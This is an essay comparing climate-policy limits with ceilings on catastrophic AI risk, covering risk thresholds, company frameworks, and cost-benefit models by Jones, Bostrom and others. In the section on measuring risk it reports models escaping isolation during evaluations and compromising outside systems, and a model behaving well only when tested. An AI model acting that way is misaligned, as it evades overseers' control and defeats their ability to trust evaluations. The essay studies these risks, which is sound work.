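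They find that carbon-intensive middle-income countries owe the rest of the world compensation, while the poorest and richest countries are owed it. Poor countries emit little and are vulnerable. Rich countries emit little for the size of their economies, and their damage is large in dollars because they have so much to lose. Counting emissions since 1960 gives much the same pattern.

The claim that rich countries are owed money depends on measuring harm in unweighted dollars. Agarwala and Tol acknowledge that equity weights would shift the damage decidedly towards poorer countries. In the example, if weighting reduces the rich country's share of world damage from 12% to 3%, that country owes money instead. Agarwala and Tol's result also changes if poor countries are much more vulnerable than the paper assumes. In their most extreme test, rich countries again owe money, and Burundi is owed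 more than a third of its national income.

### Does a limit protect the worst-off?

Equity weights give more importance to harm suffered by the poor, but a large enough gain for the rich can still outweigh it. At a weight of 15, a policy that takes $100 from the person on $3,000 a year is worthwhile if it gives the person on $45,000 more than $1,500. Simon Caney and some other philosophers reject such trades when the harm is to life, health or subsistence. They argue that people have a right not to have others impose such harm on them, however much the others gain. Dennig and colleagues mention a similar idea of justice, that the affluent today should not benefit from activities that harm the poor in the future.

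Raising *η* makes the weights work more like a right. At *η* = 5, the poorer person's dollar counts as about $760,000. But *η* also controls discounting, so a high value gives less weight to future people who are richer than people today, even if they are still poor. As *η* rises from zero, Prest and colleagues' weighted social cost of carbon first falls and then rises.

A temperature limit avoids this problem, but it doesn't limit the harm to any particular person. Suppose warming of *T*°C costs a rich region 0.2*T*² percent of its income and a poor region 2*T*² percent. At 2°C the rich region loses 0.8% and the poor one 8%. If everyone has a right not to lose more than 5%, the rich region is safe up to 5°C, while the poor region needs a limit of about 1.6°C. A third region that loses 4*T*² percent would need a limit of about 1.1°C, which the world has already passed. No limit on future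 warming can fully protect that region unless the planet cools, so its people would also need compensation or help adapting.

If Gazzotti and colleagues' estimates are roughly right, the Paris limit of well below 2°C has the same problem. Its supporters can answer that it is a political compromise and that a limit actually based on rights would be stricter. But a stricter limit costs more, and some of that cost may fall on people who also have a right to subsistence. The German council's method could account for this by adding guardrails for the damage and the abatement cost in each poor region, though there might then be no policy that stays within them all. Charging poor regions a lower carbon price would make such a policy easier to find.

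Lang's results raise a further difficulty for defending 2°C on behalf of poor countries. He calculated the world carbon price that would be best for each region on its own, and the peak warming that would follow. In his model, even Africa, the region with the most to lose, would choose a price that leads to 2.40°C. That is the lowest peak of any region, compared with 2.99°C for the United States and 3.98°C for Russia. However, the figure for Africa assumes that it pays the same carbon price as everyone else and discounts its future at Nordhaus's rate, and it ignores differences among Africans.

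When Dennig and colleagues included the poorest fifth of each region, the optimal policy let all of these groups share in economic growth, even when damage was inversely proportional to income. A sufficiently detailed cost-benefit analysis can therefore protect the poorest people without a fixed limit. But it does so only because protecting them is worth the cost in that model. If abatement cost more, the same planner might let them fall behind.

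## A ceiling on catastrophic AI risk set by decision

A risk ceiling, the maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, is a guardrail like a temperature limit. A developer that expected to exceed the ceiling would have to make its system safer or not build it, however useful the system might be.

Anyone who trains or releases an advanced AI system accepts some probability of disaster. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) pointed out that AI companies were accepting this risk without saying how much would be too much. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the promise let them define these by what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm.

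Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguished three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, and a risk threshold on the probability and severity of harm. A risk ceiling is therefore a risk threshold. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates were too unreliable to settle a decision alone.

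They did not propose a figure for AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises companies and governments on setting thresholds but does not set any of its own.

### The figures on offer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in December 2025 testimony that people would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the risk from asteroids (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). Computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much higher risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%.

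Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Arthur Compton approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the equivalent probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, which he calls the Compton constant. Compton found his estimate acceptable, but nobody had set a limit in advance.

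The table compares these figures with limits that Koessler and colleagues collected from other industries.

| Origin | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1 in 100 million a year | AI causes human extinction |
| Aaronson | 2% in total | AI causes human extinction |
| Compton | Just under 1 in 3 million, once | A nuclear test ignites the atmosphere |
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure prevents safe flight and landing |
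| British nuclear power, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 per plant a year | A member of the public dies |
| British nuclear power, lower limit | 1 in a million per plant a year | A member of the public dies |

Britain treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable and a risk below a lower limit as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The upper limit therefore applies regardless of cost, which is considered only below it.

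These British limits protect individuals, so they work poorly for an event that could kill everyone. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, each person's risk would be at the upper limit, but expected deaths would be 800,000 a year. Regulators usually set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million a year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

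Extinction would kill about 8 million times as many people as such an accident. Dividing the probability by the same factor gives about 1 in 8 trillion a year from the British figure and 1 in 800 quadrillion from the Swiss one. Both would be odd limits because they are far below the natural risk from asteroids, which humanity already lives with.

Russell's argument from nuclear power uses a much smaller adjustment. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Nothing in the nuclear figure implies that the limit for extinction should be 10 or 100 times lower. The comparison with asteroids is a better basis because it rests only on the premise that AI should not add much to the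 danger people already face, though it does not account for the benefits of AI.

He also says that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That depends on converting a total probability into a yearly one. The same article attributes a 10% extinction risk estimate to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Spread over ten years, that would be about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's 1 in 100 million.

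The aviation figure needs a similar conversion. An aircraft with a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of one if it flew all year. If a million copies of an AI system ran all year at the same hourly rate, the expected number of catastrophic failures would be about nine. A borrowed number therefore means little until someone decides whether it limits the risk per hour of use, per model or across the whole industry.

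Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, points out that the risks add up if each company treats Aaronson's 2% as the acceptable risk for each new model. After 35 independent releases at 2% each, the chance that humanity survives is less than half. Aaronson meant his figure to cover AI development as a whole, and he defends it by arguing that AI might save people from other threats. Russell's limit adds up to about 1 in a million over a century, 20,000 times lower than Aaronson's.

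### What the rules fix in December 2026

None of the main AI rules or company policies sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided on acceptable failure rates even for more ordinary high-risk uses, and that current AI standards deal almost entirely with process.

| Rule or policy | Status | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
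| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Capability levels that each company chooses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Capability levels that trigger safeguards |
| OpenAI's safety cases and reviews | Company policy, still developing | A procedure |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A procedure |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before the US Congress | A prohibited type of system |

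The EU code, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a ceiling. Under it, companies define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as tiers of model capability. They may add estimates of the probability of harm but don't have to, and the code gives no figure. The EU's AI Act itself presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but crossing this compute threshold brings extra duties, not a ban.

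The companies' own documents are no more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance. In its framework, the company promised to reduce risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either term, and it gave no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers treated each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance, since the company would accept whatever risk remained below it.

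In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Crossing the threshold obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but did not rule the model out, so the effective limit was the company's judgement that those safeguards were good enough.

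Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

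OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the resulting procedure. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. During training, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also let four outside organizations examine its work from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

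These are real constraints, and some are easy to verify. But a safety case has to argue for a definite conclusion. In an industry with a numerical limit, that conclusion can be that the risk is below the limit. Without a limit, the developer decides both what to prove and how much proof is enough.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also concerns procedure. President Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Reuters reported in December that the companies must form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.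 Those standards could include a risk ceiling, but nothing announced so far suggests that they will. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the magazine *Reason*. It has not become law. Like the Endangered Species Act in the Tellico case, it would apply whatever the costs. A court would have to decide whether a system had the listed traits, but would not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so the precision of that list would matter a great deal.

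### Working backwards from a ceiling

Koessler and colleagues took their models from engineering and transport, not climate policy. Comparing a risk ceiling with the German advisory council's climate window is therefore only an analogy, but it helps show which parts of the calculation are missing.

| Step | Climate window | Ceiling on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an indicator | Global temperature, which instruments measure | Yearly probability of catastrophe, which nobody can observe |
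| Set the bound | 2°C | For example, 1 in 100 million |
| Connect actions to the indicator | Equations fitted to measurements | Risk models that rely heavily on expert judgement |
| Compute what is permitted | About 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon after 1995 | Models below a capability threshold, or above it with safeguards |

Koessler and colleagues recommend a procedure that follows the same order. A regulator or company first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm, and sets the capability thresholds at the point where the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

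To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten groups a year try to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is then 1 in 10,000. A government decides that AI may add at most another 1 in 10,000. If all ten groups can use a new model, it may at most double each group's chance of success, so the capability threshold should be set where tests suggest a doubling. If safeguards reliably keep nine of the groups from getting help, the model may raise the tenth group's chance up to elevenfold.

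The answer depends heavily on the number of groups. With 100 groups instead of ten, and no safeguards, the same ceiling would let the model raise each group's chance by only 10%. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have intelligence about malicious actors, while companies know what their models can do, so neither can do the calculation well alone.

For loss of control, even this rough calculation is hard to begin, because nobody has a record of past attempts from which to estimate how often a system with given abilities would escape human control, or how often it would then cause a catastrophe. Capability thresholds are used in place of these estimates, much as the German council used temperature to represent many kinds of harm. But scientists could at least say roughly what 2°C would do to ice and ecosystems, whereas a capability threshold shows only that a harm has become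 possible, not how likely it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the thresholds often ignore outside conditions, such as the strength of society's defences.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on training based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is a possible counterpart to temperature in climate policy. Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would stop at an agreed level until they reached a concrete milestone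 in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Like temperature, perplexity is a single number that changes gradually, but companies don't yet measure it on a common scale. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100 units. If one divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their errors per token are 0.8 and 0.5, so a minimum of 0.7 would stop only the second. Measuring the error per character on the same text would fix this.

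The harder problem is that no one has shown how the probability of catastrophe changes with perplexity, so a limit based on it would pace development without establishing that the risk it permits is acceptable. Pachocki's milestone partly makes up for this, because developers would need more than their own confidence to go further. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on 23 November. A week later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also want companies to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up.

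Training compute resembles emissions in being easier to count in advance, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A fixed compute budget would therefore be like a carbon budget if each tonne emitted caused more warming every year. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only to pick out models that need closer examination.

A government could also try to divide a total risk among releases, as it divides a carbon budget among years. Under a 2% total, 40 releases could have about 0.05% each. But no one can tell from an uneventful release how much of the budget it used. The risks of different releases also may not be independent. If the main uncertainty is whether present training methods can produce safe systems at all, one safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe, though weak evidence if the next system is much more capable.

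Companies often avoid assessing total risk by considering only marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these baselines differ and shift. A company may compare its new model with its previous one or with a competitor's. If each of 30 models adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster, each addition may be accepted as small, although together they raise the risk by three percentage points. The temperature limit prevents this in climate policy because warming is always measured from the same pre-industrial baseline.

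### Can a limit bind if nobody can measure the risk?

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that risk is hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents, and nobody has a good understanding of how AI systems work or why they fail. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which are hard to refute when the risk is so uncertain.

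Public estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary so widely that a company free to choose its expert could meet almost any ceiling. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess and thinks catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may not be estimating the same event, since some people mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

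Supporters of a ceiling reply that developers should have to prove that the risk is low. Häggström takes this position, and PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as saying that it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". The think tank CFG finds that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and developers must demonstrate safety.

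The ceiling's effect then depends on whether a developer may proceed when nobody can produce a credible estimate. If it may, the ceiling does nothing, but if it may not, the ceiling is very strict, because a figure like Russell's is almost impossible to demonstrate. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure has a probability below 1 in 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure. It can't run such trials for a catastrophe, and Häggström adds that a model able to recognize a test may behave well only during the test.

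Engineers reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, all three fail at once only once in a billion times. But suppose there is a 1% chance that one undiscovered flaw would defeat all three, for example because they rely on the same kind of model. The risk is then about 1%, however well each safeguard performs in separate tests. Until developers can rule out such shared flaws, Russell's ceiling would amount to a moratorium on any system that might be able to cause a catastrophe.

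That makes the number less important. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and someone who thinks it is 0.1% can agree that nobody has shown it to be below 1 in 100 million, so a very low ceiling works even if they never settle their dispute. With Aaronson's 2% ceiling, the outcome would depend on how the dispute was settled, because published estimates fall on both sides of it.

But a moratorium would also stop systems that are in fact safe. Koessler and colleagues prefer a weaker rule for now, in which risk estimates inform a decision without determining it. If an estimate exceeded a threshold, the company might have to run more tests or notify a regulator, who could have the power to veto the project. This avoids relying too much on poor estimates, but leaves the final limit to the regulator's judgement. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to choosing between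 options under such uncertainty. They mention a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures, but say its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

A ceiling on release would also miss risks that arise before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their abilities. Tests of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can therefore be dangerous, so a ceiling would have to cover them too.

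### Who may accept the risk for everyone else

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Russell makes the same charge, according to Fortune (2026). The charge would hold even if the companies' risk estimates were accurate, because the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it.

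Medicine handles this problem by asking each patient for informed consent, but Häggström explains why the same rule can't govern AI. If everyone on Earth had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and most of the technology that has made people richer would have been blocked. With anything less than a veto, some people would bear the risk without consenting. He takes the argument from earlier work on large engineering projects and considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, perhaps the closest parallel.

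Häggström concludes that companies need collective consent through democratic institutions. He has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, which he says do not exist. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and suggest consulting the public. NDTV reports that Russell has urged governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

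Limits that companies set by agreement, as OpenAI's leaders propose, could come sooner and draw on better technical knowledge. But the companies profit from the systems they would be limiting, so their agreement can't replace the consent of the people at risk. OpenAI's policy paper on democratic governance accepts part of this point and calls for government intervention alongside joint action by companies.

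A vote in one country would not be enough either. An AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere, and an American or Chinese majority has no authority to accept that risk for Kenyans. The Paris Agreement is a partial precedent, since nearly every government has joined it, including those of countries that emit very little. No comparable group of governments has agreed on a ceiling on AI risk, and even one that did could not get the consent of future generations.

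A ceiling also burdens people who have not consented to it. Someone with an incurable disease might lose a treatment that a more capable system would have found in time. This weakens any claim that caution needs no consent, but a ceiling that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too lax. Voters can raise a strict ceiling later, though too late for that patient, but if a lax one had allowed extinction, nobody would be left to lower it.

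## A level of AI risk found by optimisation

A planner who sets no ceiling on AI risk can treat it as DICE treats warming, by weighing the benefits of faster progress against the danger and accepting the level of risk that gives the greatest net benefit. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built the best-known model of this choice. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), weighs the economic growth that AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone.

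### Growth against extinction

In Jones's simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. He calls the 1% "completely made up".

The planner also needs to put a value on staying alive. American safety policy values a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of extinction is about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption, so the planner should run it.

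As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so the planner eventually stops using AI. Another year of AI use is worthwhile only while that value is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here 10%/1% = 10.

How soon the value rises from 6 to 10 depends on *η*, the elasticity from the Ramsey rule. If *η* is 1, utility is logarithmic and the value rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Consumption then has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. By then the total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If *η* is 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, so the planner stops after four and a half years, when the total chance of extinction is 4%.

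The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never runs the AI.

The gap between 33% and 4% arises because utility has an upper limit when *η* is above 1. With *η* at 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today, 6.5 if people become twice as rich, and never more than 7. Extinction would take away 6 units, while unlimited wealth could add only 1. Logarithmic utility, 6 + ln *c*, has no upper limit, so enough wealth can outweigh almost any risk.

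### A single gamble

A one-off gamble shows the effect more simply. In this illustrative example, which takes its two main inputs from Jones, each year of a person's life is worth 6 years of consumption, and success permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by 55. Failure kills everyone, which counts as zero. If success raises utility by *G*, the gamble is worth taking as long as the risk of failure is below *G*/(6 + *G*).

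| *η* | Gain from 55 times the consumption | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 4.0 | 40% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1.45 | 1.86 | 24% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8% | 8% |

The value of 1.45 for *η* comes from the 2016 version of DICE. In climate models *η* mainly affects discounting and the weight given to poorer people, but here it also determines how much danger the planner accepts in exchange for wealth.

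These percentages are break-even points, not recommendations. At a 40% risk, the logarithmic planner is no better off than without AI. If waiting 20 years would make the same technology safe, a logarithmic planner looking 100 years ahead without discounting should accept at most an 8% risk to get it now. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best choice while safety work can still reduce the risk.

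### Ordinary growth and longer lives

The gamble also assumes that consumption would stay constant without AI. In his second model, Jones instead lets it grow by 2% a year. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and any extinction happens immediately. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| *η* | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
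|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *η* is 2 or 3, ordinary growth makes the planner more cautious than in the gamble, because people would eventually become rich anyway. Houlden (2024), which extends *The AI Dilemma*, also finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Longer lives, by contrast, raise the acceptable risk. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk with *η* at 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Whether AI would cure diseases therefore matters more to a cautious planner than whether it would make people rich.

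Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With *η* at 2 and unlimited consumption, lower discounting reduces it from 7% to 3%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting raises it from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so longer lives mean a larger population, and a planner who hardly discounts counts all those additional people. Someone who doesn't regard a larger population as a benefit in itself has little reason to accept a 91% risk.

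### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that AI will arrive and estimates what protection is worth. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. The paper compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

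His baseline has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. That remaining risk is the counterpart of an optimal temperature, because reducing it further would cost more than it was worth.

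If the initial risk is 2%, the planner spends 23.2% of output but accepts a remaining risk of 1.2%. A higher initial risk leads the planner both to spend more and to accept more risk, just as a cost-benefit planner may accept more warming if the climate proves more sensitive. Under a fixed ceiling, the accepted risk would stay the same.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. In 33% of runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, optimal spending would also be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as assumed. Nobody has measured that effectiveness, so the case for spending a lot is stronger than the case for any particular amount.

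Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5%, so leaving out later generations makes his spending estimate conservative. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without counting future generations. They add that counting the whole future would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which a democratic government could not demand. Leaving out later generations is a more serious omission when deciding whether to build the technology at all.

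### When to launch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, deliberately leaves out future generations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within decades without a medical breakthrough. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

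The choice is less stark if safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5%, *m*₁ is the later rate of 0.07%, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the planner launches after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would otherwise have survived the launch. If the risk halves every year, the planner waits until it is 3.4%.

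Bostrom then adds discounting and risk aversion, which usually lengthen the wait, and a better quality of life after the launch, which shortens it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study that system directly. Many of his scenarios therefore favour rapid development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full use.

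Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. But Bostrom doesn't examine how the benefits would be divided between countries, and an early launch doesn't help a dying person in a poor country if the resulting treatments never arrive there.

The 97% figure also depends on treating a 3% chance that everyone survives like the certain survival of 3% of people. If an AI killed 97% of people for certain and gave the rest 1,400 years of life, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Most people would reject that bargain, which suggests that they care about more than average life expectancy. Jones notes a related problem in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

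In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the paper doesn't support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that, all things considered, he would not endorse its focus on existing people. His 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best for someone who counts future generations, if the delays make extinction less likely.

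Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies delay without assigning a value to survival. The paper combines a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI with a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late. A developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows its original schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so keeping to the schedule takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

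This policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe if safety research is 69% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. At full speed the risk is 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, though the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed level, no policy can respect both limits, just as no emissions path could satisfy the German council's window with the stricter limit on the speed of warming. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, so a regulator still has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the loss.

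### Who receives the gains

In Jones's models, everyone has the same consumption. He notes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more, but this assumes that they would share in the gains.

Suppose only one person in ten gets the 55-fold increase in the logarithmic gamble, and everyone else's consumption is unchanged. The average gain in utility falls from 4.0 to 0.4, and the largest acceptable risk falls from 40% to 6%. The other nine gain nothing, so they should accept no risk. A 6% risk is acceptable only to a planner who lets large gains for some outweigh a danger to everyone.

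Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that the decision about how much AI risk to accept will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads who seem unusually willing to take such risks. A model in which a planner maximises total welfare is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if companies made the choice.

### What a ceiling implies about the value of survival

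The gamble can also be worked backwards from a ceiling to the value of survival that would justify it, much as a temperature limit implies a carbon price. With logarithmic utility, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is the break-even point if 4.0/(*V* + 4.0) = 1/10,000, which makes the value of survival, *V*, about 40,000 years of consumption per person-year. That is some 6,700 times the starting figure of 6. In Jones's terms, a year of life would be worth $1.6 billion instead of $250,000.

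With *η* at 2, the implied value is about 9,800, or 1,600 times the starting figure. Scott Aaronson's 2% limit implies much lower values, about 196 with logarithmic utility and 48 with *η* at 2.

An economist could reasonably object to the ceiling because nobody lives as if a year of life were worth $1.6 billion, and a government that applied this value to roads and hospitals would have no money left for anything else. If extinction is bad only because it kills the people alive today, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is hard to reconcile with how governments treat other dangers.

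But the huge value may be compensating for losses that the gamble leaves out. Suppose that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year for 200 years, until it has also increased 55-fold, and then levels off. AI brings that wealth forward by at most two centuries, whereas extinction destroys everything that would have come afterwards. The next table still assumes logarithmic utility, a constant population and the ordinary value of 6 for a year of life today.

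| How the planner counts the future | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Discounts later well-being by 1% a year | 23% |
| Discounts it by 0.1% a year | 4% |
| Counts the next 400,000 years equally | 0.01% |

The last row is the 1 in 10,000 ceiling. Someone can therefore defend it without valuing any one life extraordinarily highly, but only by counting distant generations in full and believing that humanity would otherwise last that long. Longer lives, or protection from other threats to human survival, would raise the acceptable risk again. The backward calculation shows that supporters of the ceiling cannot justify it by the value of present lives alone, but it does not discredit the ceiling.

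A very low figure can also come from a questionable input. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much immediate extinction risk a planner would tolerate in exchange for growth of 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would tolerate a risk of 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with *η* at 1.5 and about 0.001% with *η* at 2.

They set utility at zero when consumption is just enough for survival. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like a figure in dollars than a realistic multiple of subsistence. With *η* at 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption instead, the same growth and discount rates give an acceptable risk of about 8%. Their figure of 0.001% is therefore weak support for a strict ceiling.

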